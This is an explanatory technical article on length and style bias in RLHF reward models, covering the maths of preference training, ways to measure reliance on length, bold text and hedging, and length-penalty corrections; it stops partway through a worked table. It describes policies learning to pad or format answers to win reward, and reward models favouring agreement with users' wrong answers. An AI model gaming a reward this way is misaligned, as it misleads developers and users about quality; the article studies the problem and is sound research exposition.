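# Correcting Reward Models for Length and Style Bias, and Why the Corrections Fail When a Policy Is Optimised

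## How a reward model learns to favour length, and what a policy does with it

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher, whether or not the extra words improve the answer. A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people, or AI judges standing in for people, prefer. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in turning a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Length is the best-documented spurious feature in reward models, meaning a property of a response that raises its score without itself making the response better. Other examples include bold text and a confident tone.

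When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Researchers have since built many corrections that remove the influence of length, or of some other single feature, from a reward model. They usually fit and check these corrections on responses collected in advance. The policy then produces its own responses, and a reward model that appeared unbiased on the collected ones can still reward the policy for writing longer responses or for changing some other feature instead.

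### From comparisons to a number

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one an annotator preferred. To turn such labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

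$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning; a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

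$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is small when the reward model scores the response the annotator preferred well above the other, and large when it scores them in the wrong order. The formula does not include the annotator's reason for the choice.

Developers use the trained reward model to select responses or to train the policy. In best-of-N, they sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which needs no further training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores responses generated by the policy and makes those that score higher than expected more likely, keeping each update small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does the same, but uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as the expected score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly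 on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

PPO and GRPO usually work with a penalty for straying. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model from which training starts, and the penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

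The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its main purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and the divisor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can make the policy strongly favour longer responses. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the longer one $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 55.

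The formula also shows that the policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

DPO comes from reading the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

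$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so Rafailov and colleagues could substitute the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly. That term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is DPO's implicit reward. It is high when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect or repair, but the policy is still fitted to the same pairs, including any correlation in them between length and preference.

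### Why the preferred response tends to be longer

In many preference datasets, always picking the longer response matches the labels more often than chance. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this rule on three datasets and found that it agreed with between 56% and 63% of the labels. The datasets were WebGPT, which holds human judgments of long answers to open questions; Stack, which takes technical answers from the Stack Exchange sites and uses upvotes as labels; and RLCD, which consists of synthetic dialogues in which a model was instructed to write one better and one worse reply. Labels also favour other features, such as lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting,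 that response was preferred 65.5% of the time.

The preference for longer responses is not universal. In the dataset of *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses average about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a negligible difference. In the Chinese-language data of *Cheems* (2025), human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the length gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

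Annotators' general preference for longer answers has two plausible explanations. Longer answers often say more, for example by covering an exception or giving a reason, and annotators may be rewarding that content. Or they may take length itself as a sign of effort and thoroughness. An experiment with practising lawyers shows how hard these explanations are to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time. But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further judgments. For these, the researchers kept each top-quality answer and regenerated the weaker one so that it was now longer, by about as much as it had been shorter before. The better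 answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length, though this estimate is very uncertain. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias. Although they set the length of the rewrites themselves, the longer ones may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting to a word count may alter quality in other ways.

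### What comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model faces the same difficulty with less help. Preference pairs leave two things about the reward undetermined, only one of which is harmless.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, even if the amount differs between prompts. For example, adding 5 for one prompt and 2 for another doesn't change the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards related in this way imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts, so an answer that scores 7 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 4 on another.

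The other gap concerns which property earned the preference. Suppose the reward has the form $r = a\,q + b\,\ell$, where $q$ measures useful content and $\ell$ length. The probability that one response wins is then $\sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell)$, with $\Delta$ for the difference between the two responses. If in every pair the response with more content is longer by the same proportion, so that $\Delta \ell = k\,\Delta q$, this becomes

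$$\sigma\big((a + kb)\,\Delta q\big)$$

and the labels determine only the sum $a + kb$. With $k = 1$, a reward that counts only content ($a=1$, $b=0$) fits exactly as well as one that counts only length ($a=0$, $b=1$). A million more pairs of the same kind would not help.

Real data are seldom that extreme, but the lawyers' original comparisons come close. The better answer was also the longer one in all but about eleven of 1,530 pairs. When content and length are less closely correlated, only the pairs in which they disagree provide information about their separate weights, and those pairs have to outweigh the noise in the labels. Real reward models also face a harder problem than the formula suggests, because $q$ isn't measured for them, and usefulness is harder to determine from a text than length. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature can be impossible to distinguish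 from one that matters using preference data alone.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder, a factor related to both the content of a response and its label. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data contains the same relationship between length and label, so a reward model can be nearly perfect on it and still mislead a policy.

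### Finding a long answer and making an answer long

A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality when the better responses in its training data tend to be longer. This works well while length and quality remain correlated. But a policy optimised against the reward model can learn to write longer responses that are no better, and the reward model will still score them higher.

The traveller's rule rests on an association in collected data, where restaurants with longer queues tend to have better food. The owner's trick is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing and seeing what follows. Even if the association is real, we may not be able to infer anything from it about the result of the intervention. The trick works only because the association was good enough for people to rely on.

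The length of an answer in a preference dataset came about as it was written, along with its other features, whereas a policy under training controls the length of its answers directly. OpenAI describes a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them according to the reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. If padding raises the rating, the update makes padding more likely, and nothing in the process checks whether the added words are useful.

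The analogy is too harsh in one respect. Hired queuers never improve the food, but a policy that writes more may also say more, so longer responses after training are not by themselves evidence of harm. We cannot determine from the dataset how much of a longer response's extra reward the policy would earn by adding words alone. In over-optimisation, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* uses the term, the policy gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as old ones, while the reward diverges from what users want. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same source.

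### How much of PPO's gain was length

Researchers had noticed for some years that RLHF made responses longer, and mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from the longer responses. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B on the three datasets above, then sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket could not have come from moving to longer responses.

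| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with "pick the longer response" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward and length among responses to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model: PPO, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
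| Win rate: PPO, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain came from writing more. The bucket method is less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, however, because responses before and after PPO barely overlapped in length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together, the share of the gain not due to length was 15.1% on WebGPT and 56.5% on Stack. Stack's figure is probably higher partly because its starting responses were already close to the length limit.

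The length-only run is the most striking part of the paper. Singhal and colleagues threw out the learned reward and paid the policy only for approaching a target length $L$, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward ignores content, yet it reproduced nearly all of PPO's advantage. Training on it changed more than the length of the responses. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time with responses of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples won 48% with 141 tokens. The win rates came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, but a preference for long answers alone would not explain why the shorter responses had the higher win rate.

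Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this result. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference policy, so the easiest way to write a longer response is to give a fuller answer that the reference might have given anyway. Without the penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD got even longer, and win rates dropped to 53% and 51% respectively. The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained on a learned reward can beat the starting model in such an evaluation even if the reward captures little beyond length, but it doesn't show that length is worthless.

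Changing the PPO stage did not solve the problem. The team tried a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, an explicit length penalty, and leaving long responses out of the updates. On WebGPT, the variants that trained successfully cut responses from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, but they also lowered the learned reward and won only 45% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The length penalty worked as a training signal only on RLCD.

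Changing the preference data did more, but the effect varied by dataset. Balancing the data meant discarding pairs until, at each length difference, the longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote less than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) while beating ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

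Another remedy added training pairs that rank a response to the prompt above a response to a different prompt. This lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On RLCD, however, the policy trained on the new reward wrote longer responses, averaging 112 tokens against 94 with the old one, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43.

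The labels alone don't explain why the bias is so strong, since WebGPT has the mildest imbalance of the three datasets but the highest correlation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's margin on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the preferred response from the rejected one in those pairs. The pairs with large margins, including those the model got confidently wrong, mostly followed length. A fairly small set of easy pairs seems to have shaped how the model scored the rest. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar amplification in later reward models. On specially rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward-model choices, across five features including length and jargon.

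PPO itself does not cause the lengthening. When Singhal and colleagues trained with DPO, mean length still rose, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. They also trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its correlation with length was about −0.3, since a short refusal is often harmless, and PPO on that reward did not lengthen responses.

All of this work used small models from 2023. Developers have since curated their preference data with length in mind, but reward models still depend on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, and found a length-related bias in every one, although several of the newer models penalise long answers instead of favouring them.

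## Measuring how much a reward model depends on length or style

A reward model can appear to favour long answers under one measurement and penalise them under another. Fein and colleagues tested a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI whose scores rose with length across the responses in a standard benchmark. But when they lengthened correct answers to maths problems, the share that outscored a wrong answer fell from 81% to 56%. The first result is an association in collected responses, while the second comes from an intervention, which is closer to what a policy does in training. Researchers also use several measurements that fall between these two and differ mainly in how much else about the response they hold fixed.

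### Correlation across prompts and within them

The simplest measurement is the correlation between reward and length across all responses to many prompts. This pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Some questions need longer answers than others, and raw scores are not comparable across prompts.

Suppose three answers to an essay question have 400, 500 and 600 words and score 6, 5 and 4, while three answers to a factual question have 20, 40 and 60 words and score 2, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and score across all six answers is +0.82, although longer answers to the same question always score lower.

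The within-prompt correlation avoids this by correlating reward with length separately for each prompt, then averaging the results. In the example it is −1. It is also more relevant to best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues computed both correlations on 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. Ignoring sign, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 across five reward models and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. An existing correction, which fits a single relation between length and reward across all prompts, cut the pooled figure to 0.037 but raised the within-prompt figure slightly, to 0.116.

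A modest pooled correlation between length and reward can make a reward model's length bias look smaller than it is. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The reward model scored the longest candidate highest for 30.8% of prompts, and the paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That may be right, but 30.8% is still about one and a half times the 20% expected if length were irrelevant.

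Responses to the same prompt can differ in content as well as length. If the longer ones also tend to be better, a reward model that scored only quality would still show a positive within-prompt correlation between length and reward. The correlation also doesn't measure how much reward extra words add, which is what an optimised policy responds to. Two reward models can both have a correlation of 0.1 while 100 more words add ten times as much reward in one as in the other.

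### Regression on several features

Long answers often contain more lists and more bold text, so a correlation with length picks up some of the effect of formatting. Regression tries to separate them:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + b_1 f_1(y) + \dots + b_m f_m(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is a separate constant for each prompt, each $f$ measures one feature, such as the number of words or bullet points, and $\varepsilon$ is what the constant and the features leave unexplained. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much the reward differs between two responses to the same prompt that differ by one unit in the first feature and have the same values for the others. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, adjusts its rankings for style with a related regression.

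Quality is missing from the list, because nobody has a count of it. Take the earlier simplified reward $r = a\,q + b\,\ell$, with $q$ for useful content and $\ell$ for length, and suppose each extra unit of length comes with $\kappa$ extra units of content on average. A regression on length alone then estimates

$$b + a\kappa$$

instead of $b$. The estimate is positive even for a reward model that gives length no weight at all, as long as longer answers contain more. Adding a good measure of quality to the regression would solve the problem, but anyone who had one would hardly need a reward model.

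The effects of correlated features are also hard to separate. If answers with more bullet points are nearly always longer, the data contain little information about how much each feature affects the reward. Choosing which features to measure takes judgement too. *BiasReducer* (2026), a correction method, lists length and verbosity separately among its seven features, since a long answer need not be wordy. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts without a list and trains a model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences. It then keeps the explanations that seem unrelated to substance, which still requires a judgement about what counts as substance.

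Asking models for longer answers gives more variation in length but does not separate the effect of length from that of content. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. One model's median response grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. The researchers point out that the instruction changed content as well as length, so the slope of score against length reflects both. They present the length-adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis because they estimated the slope from two models and applied it to all ten in the benchmark.

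### Pairs that differ in one pattern

A more direct test compares two versions of one response. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and made copies without it. They built 200 pairs for each pattern and recorded how often a preference model scored the version with the pattern higher. If the pattern doesn't affect the scores, that should happen about 50% of the time, though with 200 pairs chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way.

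| How often the version with the pattern won (%) | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 |

All four models favour bold text, but their responses to other formatting differ. FsfairX usually scored a response lower when it contained emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger preference for lists. GPT-4 Turbo, which many researchers use as a stand-in for human judges, picked the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time.

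People have some of these preferences too. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the responses users preferred averaged 192 words, against 160 for the others, and more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. The length gap was wider in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, at 325 words against 239. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, a preference Zhang and colleagues did not find in the human votes. These are counts over collected responses, and the two sets came from different models answering different prompts, so the comparison between human and GPT-4 preferences is much weaker evidence than the matched pairs.

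Matched pairs work best when deleting the feature changes nothing else. Removing the asterisks that mark bold text meets this condition, but removing a link also removes information. Length can't be isolated this way either, because shortening an answer requires choosing which words to cut. A win rate also ignores the margin, so a reward model that always scores bold text 0.01 higher gets the same 100% as one that always scores it 5 higher.

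### Rewriting a response, then rewriting it again

For features such as length, researchers can ask a language model to do the editing. The aim is to estimate the direct effect, the average change in reward when one attribute changes and everything else about the response stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ is the response with the attribute, for example the long version, and $y(0)$ is the same response without it. The obvious method is to compare each original with its rewrite. But language models tidy up as they rewrite. They correct typos, for instance, even when the instruction tells them to change nothing else, and the reward model may well reward the tidying.

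Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They ask GPT-4o to make a short answer longer, then ask it to make the result shorter again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big)$$

Here $\text{Re}(y, \text{long})$ is the result of asking for a longer version of $y$. If an answer starts out long, RATE shortens it first, then lengthens it again and compares the two rewrites. RATE averages these differences over the whole dataset.

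In one example, the reward model ArmoRM gave a score of 0.117 to a sloppy, mostly lower-case forum answer about the history of first-person shooter games. A longer rewrite of the answer scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The effect of length would be 0.038 if measured between the original and the first rewrite, but it is only 0.007 between the two rewrites, so most of the apparent gain seems to have come from cleaning up the prose.

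The rewriter's errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The first is that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must fix typos as often when lengthening as when shortening. The second is that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on what the rewriter leaves unchanged, and one that depends on the unintended changes. The part that depends on unintended changes then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it drops out of the expected difference between their rewards.

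Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not affect reward, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. As they added more typos, a plain comparison of the two groups and the single-rewrite method both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near the correct value of zero.

On real reward models, simply comparing long with short responses gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also tested OffsetBias, whose developers had wanted to remove length bias, among other biases. The RATE results suggest that its improvement over FsfairX on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the retraining may have led it to penalise complexity.

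The two assumptions are harder to accept for length than for typos. A rewriter that lengthens an answer has to add something, perhaps an example or a definition, and one that shortens it has to leave something out. RATE counts this material as part of the length effect. It therefore estimates the effect on the reward of whatever GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer answer, and a policy in training may find easier ways to pad its answers. The rewrites can also be wrong. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it, and when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it wrote of clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues say it is not clear how an effect measured this way carries over to a policy trained on the reward.

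### Five recent reward models

Fein and colleagues chose grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset because a correct solution stays correct when it is made longer. For each problem, they used a small Llama model to write an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had the model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. They required only that the extra length not change how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, not that reward models be neutral to length in general.

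| Reward model | Pooled correlation with length, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
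| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long. Its accuracy when the correct solution was verbose came from choosing the longer one. The other four models' accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this curation can introduce the opposite bias. Yet the pooled correlation is positive for all four models, and the within-prompt correlation is positive for three of them. Someone using only the correlations would conclude that these models still reward length too much, and might correct them further in the wrong direction.

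The drop may not be due to length alone. A small model rewrote each solution once to make it verbose, so the measured effect of length also includes the effect of any clumsy or mistaken sentences the model added. The experiment has no second rewrite to cancel this out.

Hedging had a larger and more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers from four benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge. The rate at which the correct answer outscored a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On a multiple-choice version of the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The hedge also lengthens the answer slightly, so even this comparison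 doesn't completely isolate the effect of confidence, but DeBERTa strongly favours longer answers, yet it also penalised the hedge.

As with length, the researchers accept some preference for directness, so a direct correct answer may score higher than a hedged correct one. Both should score higher than any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a confident wrong one. Each of the five models failed this last condition in most cases.

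Fein and colleagues also found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave a higher reward to agreeing with it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Accuracy also varied with the position of the correct option in a list. Rewards were correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one pairing of reward model and language model. They were pooled over prompts, so they may partly reflect which models write better answers.

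### How little biased data it takes

Measuring a bias doesn't show where it came from, so Zhang and colleagues installed biases on purpose. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added back a small number of matched pairs in which only the preferred response had the pattern. Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred examples, the rates rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. For lists, 0.14% was enough to raise the rate to 71.5%.

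This is less surprising because the two responses in an added pair differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the pattern. In an ordinary pair, the responses differ in many ways, and any of those differences could explain the label. Because matched pairs isolate the pattern, they are also useful for removing a bias when the labels are reversed.

Zhang and colleagues then optimised responses against these reward models, using best-of-N sampling from a Llama-3 model that already used a lot of formatting. As the number of samples increased under the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the reward model with no added pairs.

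Training changed the policy much more. The researchers started with a model that rarely used bold text and trained it against the reward model biased towards both patterns. They compared offline DPO, which uses one batch of responses from the starting model, with iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the current policy in each of three rounds. Both methods used the same total number of prompts.

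| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Offline DPO could learn only from the formatting in the starting model's responses, where bold text was very rare. Once a policy trained with iterative DPO or PPO starts using more bold text, its next responses contain more examples for the reward model to score highly. After one round of 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO showed about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000, and later rounds added more.

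The policies also won more comparisons after an adjustment for length, so the runs don't show that formatting made the answers worse. But the judge was a model from the GPT-4 family, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favours bold text. The effect also occurred without deliberate bias. Some of the same researchers had earlier helped to train a policy by iterative DPO from the same starting model. Nobody had added biased pairs to the training data for that policy's reward model, but the policy still used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

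### Whether length should count for nothing

These measurements don't establish how much a good reward model should depend on length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mostly because longer answers contain more information. They divide quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the response is to predict from the prompt.

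Their best evidence is a control in which they repeated GPT-4's own answer three times, adding length but no information. The repeated answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of loosely related detail also lost. But GPT-4's win rate rose when they asked it for a detailed answer and fell when they asked for a concise one. Ten reward models all scored the detailed answers highest on average, then the originals, then the concise ones.

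So GPT-4 as a judge and these reward models are not necessarily rewarding word count itself. This doesn't show that the extra information was useful, because conditional entropy is high for any text that is hard to predict, whether or not the reader wanted it, and GPT-4 was both the main author and the judge. Human evaluators did agree with GPT-4, though. The concise answers won only 10.8% of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 61.6%. When Hu and colleagues used reference answers of similar length instead, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. People's choices therefore depended substantially on length or on something that came with it, and this experiment, like the lawyers' comparisons, doesn't separate the two.

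There are still good reasons to make reward models neutral to length. Writing more is easier for a policy than writing better, so even a justified reward for length encourages padding. Every extra sentence also takes readers' time, which may not bother annotators who are paid to compare two answers. Neutrality is also easy to check, because checking it requires only a word count.

Length carries information the reward model may have no other way to get, which is an argument against treating all dependence on length as bias. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Some questions also need longer answers than others. An answer to a request for a full tax guide should probably be longer than most, and a reward model that did not account for this would be worse.

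Much depends on what one means by neutrality. It could mean that reward and length are uncorrelated, or that adding length while holding content fixed doesn't change the reward. In the simplified reward above, the second definition requires $b = 0$. The first requires $b + a\kappa = 0$, and therefore

$$b = -a\kappa$$

If longer answers contain more useful content on average, this is negative. A reward model that satisfies the first definition must penalise length to cancel the credit it gives for content, so it will score a correct answer lower just because its explanation is longer. The newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests may partly do this. A negative $b$ smaller in magnitude than $a\kappa$ would explain why their scores correlate positively with length over collected responses but fall when someone pads a correct solution.

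The second definition is the better target, though it is harder to test and may be too lenient, since readers would presumably rather not have words that add nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose comparing reward models with people on the same rewritten pairs, so that the target for each feature is the rate at which people prefer it. Using RATE's double rewrites, they found that reward models chose the version with more list structure 89.5% of the time. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of those pairs, so the bias was less severe than a 50% target would suggest. The models chose the longer version only 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people more often on length than on list structure. This can happen because a reward model whose overall rate is close to 50% can still favour the longer version in the wrong cases.

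This target inherits the judges' biases, and it needs new human judgments for every feature, which in this study meant three for each of 100 pairs. Fein and colleagues instead require that length not affect whether a correct answer outscores a wrong one. This avoids both problems, but only for questions whose answers can be checked. Much of what people ask an assistant is open-ended, and for those requests a developer can count the words in every response but can't easily tell how many of them were useful.

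## Subtracting a length term from the reward score

The simplest correction leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts an amount for length from each score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ is the reduction in reward per token. A developer can set $\lambda$ by hand or estimate it from the scores the reward model gives to collected responses.

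### A fixed penalty

Under the KL-penalised objective, subtracting $\lambda|y|$ multiplies each response's weight in the optimal policy by $e^{-\lambda|y|/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, an extra 100 tokens multiplies that weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and doubling $\lambda$ to 0.002 lowers the factor to about 0.14. Because the exponent depends on $\lambda/\beta$, the same $\lambda$ can be a mild or severe penalty depending on $\beta$.

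It also depends on the scale of the reward, which has no natural unit. If one reward model's scores typically differ by 0.5 and another's by 5, a penalty that reorders many responses under the first will hardly matter under the second. Singhal and colleagues dealt with this by tying the penalty to the spread of the scores:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is a length they did not want the policy to exceed, and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in each training batch. The penalty is therefore equivalent to setting $\lambda = \sigma/N$, so a response of length $N$ loses one standard deviation relative to an empty one. RLCD was the only one of their three datasets where the reward rose during training with this penalty. On it, the policy's responses averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO, but won only 44% of comparisons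 with the ordinary PPO responses. They also tried penalising only the length beyond a threshold, but training failed in similar ways.

Others try several values for the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens during GRPO. This shortened the responses but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Estimating the penalty from scores

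Suppose a reward model scores five responses to the same prompt, and the longer ones always score higher. A least-squares line through the five points rises by 0.48 for every 100 tokens. Subtracting that slope, measured from the average length of 300 tokens, gives the corrected scores:

| Tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
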